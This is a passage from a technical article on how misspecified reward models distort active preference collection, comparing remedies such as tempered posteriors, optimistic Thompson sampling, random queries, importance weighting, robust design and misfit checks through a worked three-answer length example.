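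When answers are independent, the same correction does not detect the misfit in the three-answer example. For a one-parameter Bradley–Terry model, H is the average of d² × m(1 − m), where d is the difference in length and m is the predicted probability. J is the average of d² × (y − m)², where y is 1 if the person chose the longer answer and 0 otherwise. Under random querying with equal numbers of each pair, the best θ is 0, so every prediction is 1/2. Both (y − m)² and m(1 − m) are then 1/4 whatever the person chooses, so J equals H and the suggested learning rate is exactly 1.

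The correction also fails to detect the misfit with the 90 to 10 mix. The model predicts 68% on both pairs, and about 68% of all the answers favour the longer option. The average squared residual is 0.216, the same as for a coin that lands heads 68% of the time, because independent yes-or-no answers with a given average always have the same variance, however different the questions are. J therefore equals H again, even though the model wrongly recommends the long answer.

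Even when J and H differ, a single learning rate may not be enough. Jewson notes that it cannot in general give every parameter the right variance. Suppose repeated answers from the same rater meant that the variance for length should be ten times larger, but the variance for accuracy was already right. A learning rate of 0.1 would correct the variance for length but make the variance for accuracy ten times too large. Other methods correct each parameter separately by reshaping the loss around the best fit, but they still only give the right error bar for the best-fitting parameter, which may be far from anything people want. The formula also assumes repeated samples from a fixed source, so using it when the learner adapts its questions needs a separate justification.

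### The same questions at a lower learning rate

A wider posterior does not necessarily make infomax explore more. Suppose the three-answer learner uses a learning rate of 0.1 and has received 10,000 comparisons of short with long. The standard deviation of θ is then about 0.03 instead of 0.01, so its variance is about ten times larger. Near θ = 0, the variance that infomax computes for each pair is roughly proportional to the variance of θ. It therefore also rises about tenfold for all three pairs, and infomax selects the same pair as before.

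This also holds without the approximation. For any θ other than 0, the prediction for short against long is further from 50% than for a neighbouring pair. If the posterior is symmetric around 0, short against long therefore has the highest variance and the highest expected information gain however wide the posterior is, so no learning rate changes which pair is chosen.

With double Thompson sampling, slower updating makes the problem worse because the medium answer appears even less often. It appears only through the random fallback, which depends on chance fluctuations in the estimate making the learner fairly sure of the sign of θ. Lowering the learning rate from 1 to 0.1 leaves these fluctuations about the same size but makes the posterior about three times as wide. The probability that θ is positive then stays between 38% and 62% about two thirds of the time. If all comparisons so far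 have been between short and long answers, the average chance of a fallback drops from one in 16 to roughly one in 23,000. A learning rate above 1 would bring in the medium answer more often, but only because false certainty about the sign of θ would trigger the fallback.

In any case, SafeBayes would on average keep the learning rate at 1 here, the highest value it tries. People split evenly between short and long, so the best model has θ = 0 and an average penalty of 0.693. A posterior draw at any other θ adds about θ²/2 to that penalty. A higher learning rate narrows the posterior around 0 faster, which makes the total penalty smaller.

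### Thompson sampling with altered posteriors

Several researchers have proved regret bounds for Thompson sampling with a changed update, but mostly for learners whose model class contains the truth. Li (2013), in *Generalized Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits*, treats each candidate model as an expert. The learner picks an expert at random in proportion to its weight, follows its advice, and then multiplies every expert's weight by exp(−η × loss), where η is the learning rate. It also takes a random action in a small share of rounds. For squared error, the proof sets η to about 0.17 and shows that regret grows no faster than T^(2/3) over T rounds. It assumes that one expert correctly predicts every action's average reward. Li remarks that the earlier Thompson sampling proofs he reviews, except one that averages over the prior, never needed the weights to be Bayesian probabilities.

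A low learning rate can help even when the model class is correct. *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling* (Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards that depend on a weighted sum of d features. Earlier proofs widened the posterior by hand, and the paper shows that lowering the learning rate has the same effect. Widening helps because an ordinary posterior may narrow so fast that it rarely produces a draw optimistic enough to try the best action. The paper's regret bound grows exponentially with d if the learning rate doesn't shrink as d grows. At a learning rate of 1/d, the bound is of order d^(3/2) × √T, ignoring a logarithmic factor.

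With a learning rate of 1/d, a reward model with 4,096 features would need 4,096 answers to move the posterior as far as one answer normally does. The bound is also worse than the best possible by a factor of √d, or 64 here. The proof assumes that some θ in the class generates the rewards, so it gives no reason to expect that such a low rate would protect a misspecified learner.

*Generalized Regret Analysis of Thompson Sampling using Fractional Posteriors* (Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues, 2023) studies the case in which each action has its own separate reward distribution. Any fixed learning rate between 0 and 1 then gives regret of order √(KT log K) for K actions over T rounds, again assuming that the model class is correct. In the experiments, a lower rate made the learner hold on to its prior for longer, which helped if the prior was informative and hurt if it was wrong. When the main danger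 was settling on an action slightly worse than the best, the worst runs did worse with a learning rate near 1 than with a moderately lower one.

However, widening the posterior can increase regret. In *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019) compared exact Thompson sampling with two versions that drew from a distorted posterior, one with 4.5 times the correct standard deviation and one with 0.3 times. The game had two actions with mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, and the prior favoured the worse one. Both distorted versions had higher regret over 100 rounds. The wide version kept trying the worse action for too long, and the narrow one mostly stayed with it.

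Phan and colleagues also prove that even a small constant error in the posterior can make regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds. For some kinds of error, including those of certain ensembles, adding random actions at a slowly falling rate brings the average regret to zero. The random actions work because they make the exact posterior concentrate on the truth. They would not help in the earlier lock-in example, where both models are false.

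### Optimism as part of the loss

Some failures need a different loss because no learning rate can fix them. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2021) gives an example with two actions and N models, one of which is true. Every model predicts a reward of 0.5 for action 1. The true model predicts 1 for action 2, and all the others predict less than 0.5. Unless the learner draws the true model, it takes action 1 and learns nothing, since all the models predicted that result equally well. Changing the learning rate makes no difference because it multiplies evidence that is zero. With 1,000 models and 1,000 rounds, the expected regret is at least 184 out of a possible 500.

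Zhang's remedy is to use

loss = η × (predicted reward − observed reward)² − λ × (the model's highest predicted reward, up to a cap).

The second term favours models in which some available action is very good, whether or not the learner took it. In the example, the true model gains on the others in every round, and with a suitable λ the learner finds it after about √T rounds.

This variant also has a guarantee under misspecification. Suppose one of the N models is within δ of the true mean reward for every prompt and action, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and there are K actions. If the developer tunes λ to δ, the bound becomes

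regret ≤ 4√((K + 2) T ln N) + 12√(K + 2) × δT.

The second term allows a fixed loss per round, as in the earlier bounds for misspecified bandits. With 16 candidate answers and δ = 0.01, that loss could be as high as 0.51, about half the range of rewards, so the bound is a weak guarantee.

Optimism would not find the medium answer in the three-answer example. The bonus favours values of θ that predict a very high score for some answer, and every θ other than 0 gives the highest score to the short or the long answer. A larger bonus would just favour more extreme values of θ.

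The results differ in what they assume.

| Result | Change to the update | Does the class have to contain the truth? |
|---|---|---|
| Li | Any suitable loss, plus some random actions | Yes |
| Jaiswal and colleagues, separate actions | Learning rate below 1 | Yes |
| Jaiswal and colleagues, linear rewards | Learning rate of 1/d | Yes |
| Phan and colleagues | Errors in the posterior, plus some random actions | Yes |
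| Zhang | Bonus for optimistic models | No, but it must come within δ |

All five concern rewards that the learner observes directly, not comparisons between two answers. Cai and colleagues' method generates the outcomes that the learner has not seen, and *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) extends it to settings with a new context in each round. Imperfect predictions again add a lasting penalty. Cai and colleagues showed that this penalty cannot be avoided in general in the version without contexts.

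### What a slower update can repair

The classification by Dai and colleagues implies that lowering the learning rate doesn't change whether a misspecified Thompson sampler cycles between two models or locks in to one. The signs of the actions' log-odds drifts determine the long-run outcome, and a learning rate multiplies every drift by the same positive number, which leaves the signs unchanged.

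In the cycling example, a learning rate of 0.1 reduces the drifts from −0.30 and +0.40 to −0.03 and +0.04. They still balance when the learner takes action 1 in 57% of rounds, so the average loss stays at 0.043 per round. However, the learner appears confident far less often. At the ordinary rate, the posterior probability of one model or the other was above 90% nearly a third of the time. By the same continuous approximation, this happens in only about one round in a thousand at a rate of 0.1, so a developer would no longer mistake the state of the posterior for a finished result.

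In the lock-in example, slower learning reduces the effect of early luck but increases the effect of the starting belief. If the learner starts from even odds, its chance of settling on the worse action falls from 41% to about 29%. If it starts with a 65% belief in the model that recommends the worse action, that chance rises from 53% to about 72%. Jaiswal and colleagues found the same trade-off in their experiments with correct models. A low learning rate is a good choice for someone who trusts the prior more than the first few hundred answers.

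In preference collection, a lower rate is most justified when a few raters give many answers, since the learner would otherwise treat repeated opinions as independent evidence. The developer can then set the rate from the data by computing the sandwich covariance rater by rater. A lower rate will also delay any stopping rule that waits for the posterior to narrow. A robust loss is worth trying when careless clicks on easy comparisons are common, provided the developer has checked that they really are careless. But if the reward model cannot give the medium answer the highest score, neither change will fix that, and the developer has to change the model class.

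## Changing what the model can represent and which questions are asked

In the three-answer example, adding length² as a feature lets the reward model rank the medium answer first. The model then scores an answer as θ × length + φ × length². With θ = 4 and φ = −1, the short, medium and long answers score 3, 4 and 3. Only differences in scores matter, so these scores fit people's true utilities of 0, 1 and 0 exactly.

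### Uncertainty in the right place

The learner may still begin by comparing short with long. If that pair splits evenly, the two answers score the same, so θ = −4φ. The medium answer then scores −φ more than either of them, but comparing short with long cannot determine φ. The medium answer could be best by one point, if φ is −1, or worst by one point, if φ is 1.

The posterior now reflects this gap. With a standard normal prior on each weight, the standard deviation of the learner's prediction for medium against short stays at about 6 percentage points, however many times people compare short with long. Under the one-parameter model, it fell to a quarter of a percentage point after 10,000 comparisons. If the choices split evenly, infomax switches from asking about short against long to asking about long against medium after about 40 comparisons. About half of double Thompson sampling's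 draws now rank the medium answer first, so at least five in six of its questions include that answer.

Widening the class has drawbacks. Someone has to think of the missing feature, or at least a family of features that contains it. The wider model can also be badly wrong outside the range of its data. With θ = 4 and φ = −1, an answer of length 5 scores −5, which is 8 points below the short answer, so the model predicts that only one person in 3,000 would prefer it. The three comparisons don't support such a confident prediction.

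The third drawback of adding features is that the model needs more data. In Lattimore and colleagues' formula for ordinary prediction, the error from limited data is of order d/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of answers. With 100 features and 10,000 answers, d/n is 0.01. With 1,000 features it rises to 0.1, and to offset that the developer would need either ten times as many answers or a large reduction in the misfit. Adding every square and pairwise product of LLaMA 7B's 4,096 features would create 8.4 million new ones. A neural network learns which combinations matter instead of listing them all, but it still needs answers that distinguish between them.

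Barlas and colleagues describe a compromise by Overstall and colleagues, who use a flexible model to predict people's answers when calculating a question's value, but a simpler rule to learn from the answers people give. This can improve the choice of questions, but the final scores still come from the simpler rule.

### Separate scores for groups, or no scores at all

When the misfit comes from pooling different raters, the reward model needs information about who is answering. Suppose half the raters choose A over B 73% of the time and the other half choose B 73% of the time. A single score for each response fits the pooled 50% perfectly but cannot represent the disagreement. A model with separate scores for each group can, but assigning raters to groups takes several answers from each rater. If each group's preferences were already known, ten answers on comparisons like this one would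 typically bring the odds on a rater's group to about 100 to one.

The developer then has to combine the groups' scores, but the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't put them on a common scale. If one group chooses A over B 95% of the time, its scores put A about 3 points ahead. If an equally large group chooses B 73% of the time, its scores put B about 1 point ahead. Averaging the scores favours A, but the first group may answer more consistently without caring more.

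A general preference model has no scores. It directly predicts how often people prefer one option to another, so it can represent any pattern of preferences. If the model can adjust its prediction for each pair independently, the mix of questions no longer changes the best fit, provided people compare every pair often enough. In the earlier example, where A beats both B and C 60% of the time but the fitted scores rank B first, such a model would correctly predict that A beats both.

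This flexibility gives the model more to learn. Scores for 16 answers involve 15 independent differences, while a general model has 120 pairs to predict. In practice a network shares information between pairs, but it has less structure to rely on. Double Thompson sampling may also have no best answer to draw. Munos and colleagues instead aim for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For a symmetric cycle of three answers, that policy gives each answer a third of the time. Since Huang and colleagues found only small gains from modelling cycles, a general model is hard to justify unless a developer has found cycles that matter.

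### A fixed share of random questions

If the developer doesn't know what the reward model class leaves out, the simplest precaution is to draw a fixed share of the questions from the distribution on which the reward model will be used. With a 10% share, no type of comparison can be more than ten times as common in use as in training, however the query rule chooses the rest. This also caps the multiplier in Tang and colleagues' error bound at ten.

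The original three-answer model, which uses only length, shows how much protection this provides. Suppose the query rule compares the medium answer with the short one 90% of the time and the long answer with the medium one 10% of the time, while all three pairs are equally common in the target distribution.

| Share of random questions | Best-fitting θ | Active learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.78 | 20% |
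| 10% | 0.63 | 14% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 2% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

Making 10% of the questions random removes less than a third of the extra loss, and the loss nearly disappears only when half are random. Even then, θ is positive, so the model still recommends the long answer. In the wider class with squared length, a small share of random questions reduces the loss much more, because it guarantees some comparisons with the medium answer and the model can learn from them. Random questions also provide data for checking the fit, whichever class the learner uses.

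### Weighting answers back to the target distribution

Importance weighting keeps the selected questions but changes how much each answer counts. Each comparison's weight is its share of the target distribution divided by its share of the questions asked. If the learner asks about medium against short 45% of the time, long against medium 5% and short against long 50%, and the target is an equal mix of the three, the weights are 0.74, 6.67 and 0.67. The weighted best fit is θ = 0, the same as under random querying. Bach's theory supports this correction, and Tang and colleagues cite work in which weighting by estimated ratios was effective.

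The price is a noisier estimate, because a few answers can carry much of the weight. A common measure is the effective sample size,

n / Σ (target share² / question share),

which is the number of equally weighted answers that would give about the same precision. For the mix above, it is 37% of n, so 10,000 answers are worth about 3,700. If long against medium made up only 0.1% of the questions, ten answers would carry a third of the total weight, and the effective sample size would fall to about 90. If the learner never asked about that pair, no weight could make up for it.

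Infomax makes the problem worse because it always picks the top pair. Suppose a prompt has 120 pairs, and infomax chooses 90% of the questions while the rest are chosen at random. Reweighting the answers to match random querying gives the top pair a weight of about 0.009 and every other pair a weight of 10. The random questions then carry 99% of the total weight, so the developer has paid for many answers that hardly count. Estimating weights for broad kinds of comparison would make them less extreme, but the developer would have to decide which differences between comparisons matter, and could overlook the same feature the reward model lacks.

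Farquhar and colleagues found that weighting helped linear regression but not their neural networks. Weighting therefore suits a simple reward model on fixed features better than a large network. It works best when the query rule draws questions at random with probabilities never close to zero.

### Representative and de-amplifying questions

Tang and colleagues build protection against misfit into the choice of each question. Their first rule, R-I, uses the score

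expected information gain × (1 − λ × distance after asking / distance before asking).

The distance is between the questions asked so far and a sample from the target distribution. Tang and colleagues measure it by the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares average similarities within and between two samples. The number λ sets how much weight the rule gives to representative questions. At λ = 0, the rule is ordinary expected information gain.

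In the three-answer example, the learner's next question depends on λ. Suppose the learner has compared only short with long, and the distance treats the three pairs as separate kinds of question. With the length-only model, the learner would still choose short against long at λ = 0.25 or 0.5, because that comparison appears to offer so much more information than the others. At λ = 1, repeating that comparison would score zero, so the learner would ask about a neighbouring pair instead.

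Tang and colleagues' second rule, R-IDeA, adds a factor for de-amplification, which means making errors offset each other. If the truth is 10 and the best-fitting model predicts 8, a learner that predicts 9 has a squared error of 1, while one that predicts 7 has a squared error of 9. Both are one unit from the best fit, but the second learner's estimation error adds to the misfit. They want to ask questions where the errors add up like this, so that the answers will reduce them.

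Since the truth and the best fit are unknown, R-IDeA trains a second model to fit the existing answers while differing from the current model by about τ or more. It then multiplies the R-I score by a factor that rises with the gap between the two models' predictions. But a large gap does not indicate the direction of the error. If the truth is 1, the best fit is 0 and the learner predicts 10, the gap is large but the errors have opposite signs. The paper's proof that a large enough gap identifies de-amplifying questions does not account for this case, so only its experiments support this part of the rule.

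The results of those experiments are encouraging but depend on the settings. In the main tests, Tang and colleagues fitted a straight line to a quadratic curve, located two sound sources with a model that had the wrong signal strengths, and chose blood-sampling times with a wrong model of how the body absorbs a drug. R-IDeA had the lowest error in all three. But when they added a cubic term to the curve, both R-I and R-IDeA did worse than random selection at λ = 0.25. R-IDeA also did worse than random selection at λ = 0.25 in the drug task and at λ = 1 in the sound task. These results don't support any single recommendation about λ, and Tang and colleagues leave automatic tuning to future work.

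Barlas and colleagues tested R-IDeA on data with outliers. In linear regression, it did worse than ordinary Bayesian selection, with a root mean square error of 3.16 against 2.70. In their drug task, it had the lowest root mean square error but was extremely overconfident, with an average logarithmic penalty of 114 against 4.4 for ordinary selection. Asking representative questions does not stop an ordinary Bayesian update from giving outliers too much weight.

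### Gibbs expected information gain

Barlas and colleagues use a generalised posterior both to learn from answers and to choose questions. For each possible answer, they compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the generalised posterior after that answer and the learner's current beliefs. They average these divergences to get the Gibbs expected information gain, weighting each answer in proportion to the average of exp(−η × loss) under current beliefs. With the logarithmic penalty and η = 1, the weights are the predicted probabilities and the result is ordinary expected information gain.

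A lower learning rate η gives unlikely answers more weight in the rule's planning. If every model gave an answer a 10% probability, the answer's weight would be 10% at η = 1 and 25% at η = 0.5. A robust loss changes the weights differently and can reduce the influence of answers that look like contamination.

In the most relevant of their four tasks, a simulated person compares two baskets of goods on a scale from 0 to 1. The learner asks ten questions, and the table gives its average prediction error over 50 runs. The generalised update uses a learning rate of 0.6. In the outlier condition, each answer has a 40% chance of being shifted downwards.

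| How the learner chooses | How it updates | Correct model | Outliers | Wrong noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gain | Ordinary Bayes | 0.144 | 0.205 | 0.346 |
| Ordinary gain | Generalised | 0.169 | 0.189 | 0.354 |
| Gibbs gain | Generalised | 0.139 | 0.150 | 0.322 |
| Random | Generalised | 0.131 | 0.155 | 0.354 |

Random questions with the generalised update performed best when the model was correct and nearly tied with the Gibbs gain under outliers, though these differences are within the margin of error. Under outliers, they also did much better than ordinary Bayesian selection, so the generalised update could account for most of the improvement. Combining that update with ordinary question selection worked less well, which supports using the same loss for the update and for question selection. Under outliers, each run took about 134 minutes with the Gibbs gain and 80 minutes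 with random questions.

In the drug task, the Gibbs gain had a clearer advantage when half the observations were outliers, beating both ordinary Bayesian selection and random questions combined with the same robust update. But when the model was correct, the Gibbs gain was much less accurate than ordinary Bayesian selection, because the learning rate of 0.2 made it learn slowly. A low rate also hurt performance in linear regression, where the prior was badly wrong. Barlas and colleagues have no method for choosing the rate before any data arrive.

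The tests covered outliers and wrong noise assumptions, but not a model whose scores have the wrong form. In the three-answer example where the model uses only length, the Gibbs gain would not help. Once the posterior is narrow around θ = 0, a lower learning rate η with the logarithmic penalty multiplies the gain for every pair by about η², so the pair of short and long answers still has the highest gain.

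### Planning for the worst case

Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, treat question selection as a game. The experimenter chooses a question, or a probability of asking each one. An imaginary opponent then changes the joint distribution of parameters and answers to make the experiment as uninformative as possible. The opponent must keep the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the experimenter's model within a limit. Otherwise, it could make the answers to every question unrelated to the parameters, and the experimenter would learn nothing about them.

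The solution has a single robustness parameter α, between 0 and 1. The experimenter should maximise a quantity called Sibson's mutual information and update beliefs with a tilted posterior. This is the generalised posterior with the logarithmic penalty and a learning rate of α, here derived from the worst case instead of adopted as a precaution. A larger budget for the opponent means a smaller α. When α is close to 1,

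robust gain ≈ ordinary gain − ((1 − α)/2) × variance of the information gained.

The rule therefore favors questions with a reliable information gain. Suppose one question always yields 0.58 units of information, while another yields either 0 or 1.2 with equal probability. The second has a higher average, 0.60, but a variance of 0.36. At α = 0.8 its robust gain is about 0.56, so the rule picks the first.

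In one test, the experimenter divides 100 people between two versions of a product to estimate each version's success rate. The results vary more between experiments than the model assumes. With ordinary Bayes, the best division gave an error of 0.106. A random division with a tilted posterior at α = 0.237 reduced the error to 0.090. Combining that α with the maximin choice of division reduced it to 0.073, so the update and the choice each contributed about half the improvement.

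With too much caution, the benefit disappeared, and at α = 0.011 the error was 0.120, higher than with ordinary Bayes. For every α up to 0.147, the rule assigned all 100 people to one version, so the estimate for the other came entirely from the prior. Some of these experiments had the lowest average errors in the test, even though a developer who needed to compare the two versions would want data on both. The rule and the error measure can therefore both favor experiments that are poorly suited to that comparison.

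In a linear regression with heavy-tailed noise, the model had the right average relationship and was wrong only about the noise. Ordinary Bayesian selection already worked well, with an error of 0.257, and the maximin choice lowered this only to 0.247. Random questions had an error of 0.462 even with the most cautious update.

Abdulsamad and colleagues also found that sampling error in the estimated gain can lead to poor choices, because a question can rank first when its gain is overestimated by chance. They reduced this problem by choosing at random among questions with high estimated gains. Random selection would also make importance weighting practical if the probabilities were not too concentrated on a few questions.

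Maximin selection has the same limitation as the Gibbs gain in the three-answer example. When the posterior is narrow, maximin selection multiplies every pair's gain by about the same factor, α, so the learner keeps comparing the short answer with the long one.

### Improving the reward model without improving the policy

Even questions that improve the reward model overall may do little for the system trained on it. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) studied simulated robots that learn from comparisons of short clips of behaviour. The clips that caused the most disagreement within an ensemble often showed behaviour that the current policy no longer produced, so the answers improved the reward model in places the robot seldom visited. Infomax made the same kind of choice in the four-answer example.

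Hu and colleagues' remedy is to choose random pairs from the policy's recent behaviour, typically its ten latest runs. They also trained the policy more often on recent experience and reused shorter pieces of each comparison. The full method beat disagreement-based systems on six walking and balancing tasks and learned efficiently on three robot-arm tasks. When they added the components one at a time, choosing pairs from recent behaviour helped on its own.

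This complicates the advice to include a fixed share of random questions. In walking tasks, drawing 20% or 50% of the questions from the robot's whole history lowered performance compared with using only recent behaviour. A developer should therefore draw the random questions from the current language model's outputs, and draw new ones as the model changes. Asghari and colleagues already drew their candidates from the current model, which largely avoids the problem.

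Recent behaviour can also leave out options that people might prefer. If training has pushed a language model to write only long answers, its recent outputs will include no medium ones for people to choose. Including some comparisons with the original model's answers would guard against this, but would make preference collection somewhat less efficient. Hu and colleagues used a scripted judge that always chose the clip with the higher true reward, so their results do not show how this trade-off works with people whose preferences the reward model cannot represent.

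### Knowing which features to ask about

A developer can also aim questions at the features that earlier data covered poorly. Merker and colleagues do this for robots that have already learned from demonstrations. They sort the features into those that people taught well, those that people neglected, and those irrelevant to the task. They then set a new prior that keeps the earlier estimates for well-taught features, starts afresh on neglected ones, and holds the weights of irrelevant ones near zero. Expected information gain then targets the neglected features without any change to the query rule.

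In simulations, this prior raised the reward by an average of 13.0% over standard active learning after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one configuration. In a study with 12 people, the prior and an explanation of what to look at each improved the learned reward. But that study gave the system the correct list of neglected features, so it tested the questions without testing whether the system could identify those features itself.

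When the simulated system wrongly diagnosed a well-taught feature as neglected, it erased what the demonstrations had shown and needed extra answers to recover. Explanations also had a drawback, because if people look only at the neglected feature, their answers do not show how to balance it against the others. With one neglected feature, performance under the new prior and explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined.

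The method also assumes that the list of candidate features is complete. It could select questions about squared length if that feature were on the list, but it could not detect that it was missing. Targeted questions are therefore most useful after a developer has some idea of the cause.

### Matching the remedy to the misfit

The evidence is much stronger for some remedies than for others. The table lists the best-supported remedy for each kind of misfit, even where that evidence is thin.

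| Misfit | Remedy and evidence | Labelling cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing features or capacity | Widen the class and include some random questions. Huang and colleagues' larger model was much more accurate, though it differed in more than size. | Grows with the number of features the data must separate | Features nobody included, and errors outside the range of the data |
| Wrong link between scores and choices | Often none, if only the ranking matters. Moderate noise hardly changed the rankings in Jayasinghe and colleagues' simulations. | None for the ranking | Wrong percentages, which can mislead the query rule |
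| Different raters pooled into one score | Model groups separately. Siththaranjan and colleagues' reward models favoured harmful answers far less often when trained on one standard than on two. | Several answers from each rater on contested comparisons | How to weigh one group against another |
| Cyclic preferences | Use a general preference model, though Huang and colleagues' small gains came from adding a cyclic term to the scores. | Answers on many more pairs | There may be no single best answer |
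| Preferences that change during questioning | Model the time or session and repeat some questions. This is untested here; Keswani and colleagues showed only that selection can lose its advantage after a change. | Repeated questions throughout the session | Which of a person's answers should count |
| Systematic mistakes by raters | Add answers from an independent check. No query rule can distinguish a shared mistake from a preference using votes alone. | Expert time or automatic tests | Questions that nobody can check |
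| Outliers or wrong noise | Use a generalised or tilted update, then consider a matching query rule. Barlas and colleagues and Abdulsamad and colleagues both found lower errors in simulations. | No extra answers, but slower learning if the model was right | Missing features and pooled preferences |
| Unknown | Draw a fixed share of questions from current use. This limits distortion in theory, but Hu and colleagues found that drawing from old behaviour wastes answers. | The random share of the budget | Whatever the class cannot represent |

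## Watching for failure and deciding when to stop asking

A developer who draws a fixed share of questions at random can also use those questions to check whether the reward model fits. The questions the learner selects are a poor substitute because they can hide the misfit, as in the three-answer example.

### Checking predictions on random comparisons

A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Draw about 10% of the questions at random, using current prompts and the current language model's answers.
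2. Record the reward model's prediction for each of these comparisons before training on the person's choice.
3. Sort the comparisons into types, and compare the average prediction for each type with the share of people who chose each answer.
4. Ask some questions again, both of the same person and of other people.
5. Fit a wider model class to the same answers, and see whether it predicts them better or recommends something else.

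The third step needs enough answers to tell a real gap from chance. If the model predicts a share p, then to put a gap three standard errors away from zero,

answers needed ≈ 9 × p(1 − p) / gap².

With θ at 0, the three-answer model predicts that 50% of people choose the medium answer over a neighbour, but 73% do. This 23-point gap should reach three standard errors after about 43 answers. If 10% of a run of 1,000 questions are random comparisons, about 67 of those 100 will include the medium answer, and the expected gap will be 3.8 standard errors.

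Because of sampling noise, the observed gap would exceed three standard errors only about half the time with exactly 43 answers, about four times in five with 67, and nine times in ten with about 80.

A developer who doesn't suspect that medium length matters would not think to group comparisons by whether they include the medium answer. Checking each pair separately is safer, because pooling the two neighbouring pairs would hide the problem. With 33 answers per pair, both gaps would be about 2.7 standard errors. The sum of their squares would be about 14, which a correct model would exceed in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs.

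Checking many types increases the risk of false alarms. If the model is correct and the developer checks 20 types, the chance that at least one gap exceeds two standard errors is about 60%. For three standard errors it is about 5%.

Rare types of comparison are a bigger problem. If a type makes up 1% of use, a random sample of 100 misses it 37% of the time, and collecting 43 examples of it takes about 4,300 random comparisons. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) suggests training a second model to predict where the reward model's errors are large. The developer could then ask more questions there. The extra answers should come from new comparisons, since some of the largest errors in any sample are due to chance.

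Asking people to pick the best of all three answers would be another efficient check. No single pairwise comparison contradicts the length model, because a vote for medium over short fits a taste for length and a vote for medium over long fits a taste for brevity. The Bradley–Terry formula extends to three-way choices by making each answer's share of the votes proportional to e^score. The length model then gives the medium answer at most a third of the votes, whatever the value of θ, while people would choose it 58% of the time. About 34 three-way choices would put that gap at three standard errors.

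### Separating noise from misfit

Repeating questions helps explain a mismatch between the model's predictions and raters' choices, and it can also reveal differences between raters when the predictions match. Suppose people split evenly between the short and the long answer, as the model predicts. If every rater is indifferent, a person who gets the question twice makes the same choice half the time. If half the raters always choose the long answer and half always choose the short one, everyone repeats their own choice, but two different people still agree only half the time.

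Real differences would be less extreme. If half the raters choose the long answer 73% of the time and the other half choose it 27% of the time, a rater asked the same question twice makes the same choice 61% of the time. Distinguishing that from 50% at three standard errors takes about 200 repeated questions. Raters may also remember their first choice, so the developer should leave time between the repeats and swap the order of the two answers.

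Asking many people the same question shows how well any model could do without knowing who is answering. When 73% prefer the medium answer, no such model can have an average logarithmic penalty below 0.58. The length model's penalty is 0.69, so 0.11 of it comes from misfit. When the choice is between the short and long answers, 0.69 is already the lowest possible penalty. Because the model's penalty is the same on both questions, repeated votes are needed to show that it could improve only on the first.

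| Predictions and choices | Repeated questions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Match | People agree with their own earlier answers no more often than with other people's | Ordinary noise |
| Match | People agree with their own earlier answers more often than with other people's | Raters with different preferences pooled into one score |
| Differ | Answers are stable | Missing features, missing capacity or a wrong link |
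| Differ | Agreement falls as more time passes between repeats | Preferences that change during questioning |
| Match | Answers are stable but contradict independently checked facts | Systematic mistakes by raters |

### Refitting a wider class

A developer who suspects a missing feature can add it and refit the model without collecting more answers. Suppose that in the run of 1,000 questions, the 90% not chosen at random all compare short with long. A model that includes squared length fits the roughly 67 comparisons with the medium answer much better than the length-only model, and makes the whole dataset about 1,600 times as probable. Without the random comparisons, both models would predict an even split between short and long, so refitting would not show that a feature was missing.

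Sloman and colleagues recommend testing the model class for misspecification and cite a 1982 paper by Halbert White, whose test compares H and J, the two quantities in the sandwich covariance. H and J are equal here because the fitted θ is 0, so the test would miss the misfit despite clear evidence of it in the data. Comparing predictions with choices for each pair is simpler and works better here.

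Sloman and colleagues also suggest alternating between flexible models and visual inspection, using each round to respecify the model. This is sensible, but a developer who tries adding dozens of features will find some that fit by chance. The developer should therefore test each feature on new random comparisons before deciding whether to keep it.

### Stopping on false certainty

It is dangerous to stop collecting comparisons once the posterior strongly favours one answer, though many developers would. Suppose the long answer in the three-answer example is worth 0.2 instead of 0, and double Thompson sampling has no random fallback. Then no draw from the posterior ranks the medium answer first, so every question compares the short answer with the long one.

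People choose the long answer 55% of the time, and θ settles near 0.1 with a standard deviation of about 1/√n after n comparisons. After 400 comparisons, the estimate is typically two standard deviations above zero, which gives a 98% posterior probability that longer is better. Two draws from the posterior then favor different answers less than 5% of the time.

A rule that stops at this point never compares the medium answer with anything, and it recommends an answer worth 0.2 when one worth 1 was available. The model also appears accurate, because it predicts that 55% of people will choose the long answer over the short one, and 55% do. About 50 comparisons with the medium answer would have revealed the problem at three standard errors.

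With a learning rate of 0.1, the posterior takes about 4,000 answers to become equally concentrated. The extra 3,600 answers all concern the same pair, so the developer pays for ten times as many answers and gets the same bad recommendation.

Checking the rule after every answer can also make the learner stop by chance. If people were exactly indifferent between short and long, the posterior's centre would eventually wander far enough from 0 to satisfy the rule. The learner would then stop, apparently certain that people preferred one to the other.

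A better stopping rule would also require evidence from outside the learner's own choices:

- On random comparisons, the predictions match people's choices for every common type, with enough answers to have found a gap that would change the recommendation.
- The recommended answer holds up in direct comparisons with other answers that the current language model writes.
- A wider model class fitted to the same answers makes the same recommendation.
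- Further answers no longer improve predictions on random comparisons by enough to justify their cost.

If the reward model's predictions have stopped improving but still don't match people's choices, the developer should stop asking the same kind of question and change the model class. More comparisons would only give a more precise estimate of the best fit within a class that can't represent those preferences.

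### Query budgets and biased answers

Checking against votes doesn't help if the votes are misleading. In a working paper, Gaikwad tries to quantify what a learner can achieve with a limited number of queries when feedback is biased on some prompts.

It assumes that a share α of prompts is "hard" and considers two possible worlds, whose true rewards differ only on those prompts. There, people's choices depart from an even split by ε. On all other prompts, their choices are coin tosses. Let γ be the average value lost by following the best policy for the wrong world. The main theorem states that, for any learner that sees n prompts,

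worst-case loss ≥ (γ/4) × exp(−nακ), where κ = 4ε × atanh(2ε).

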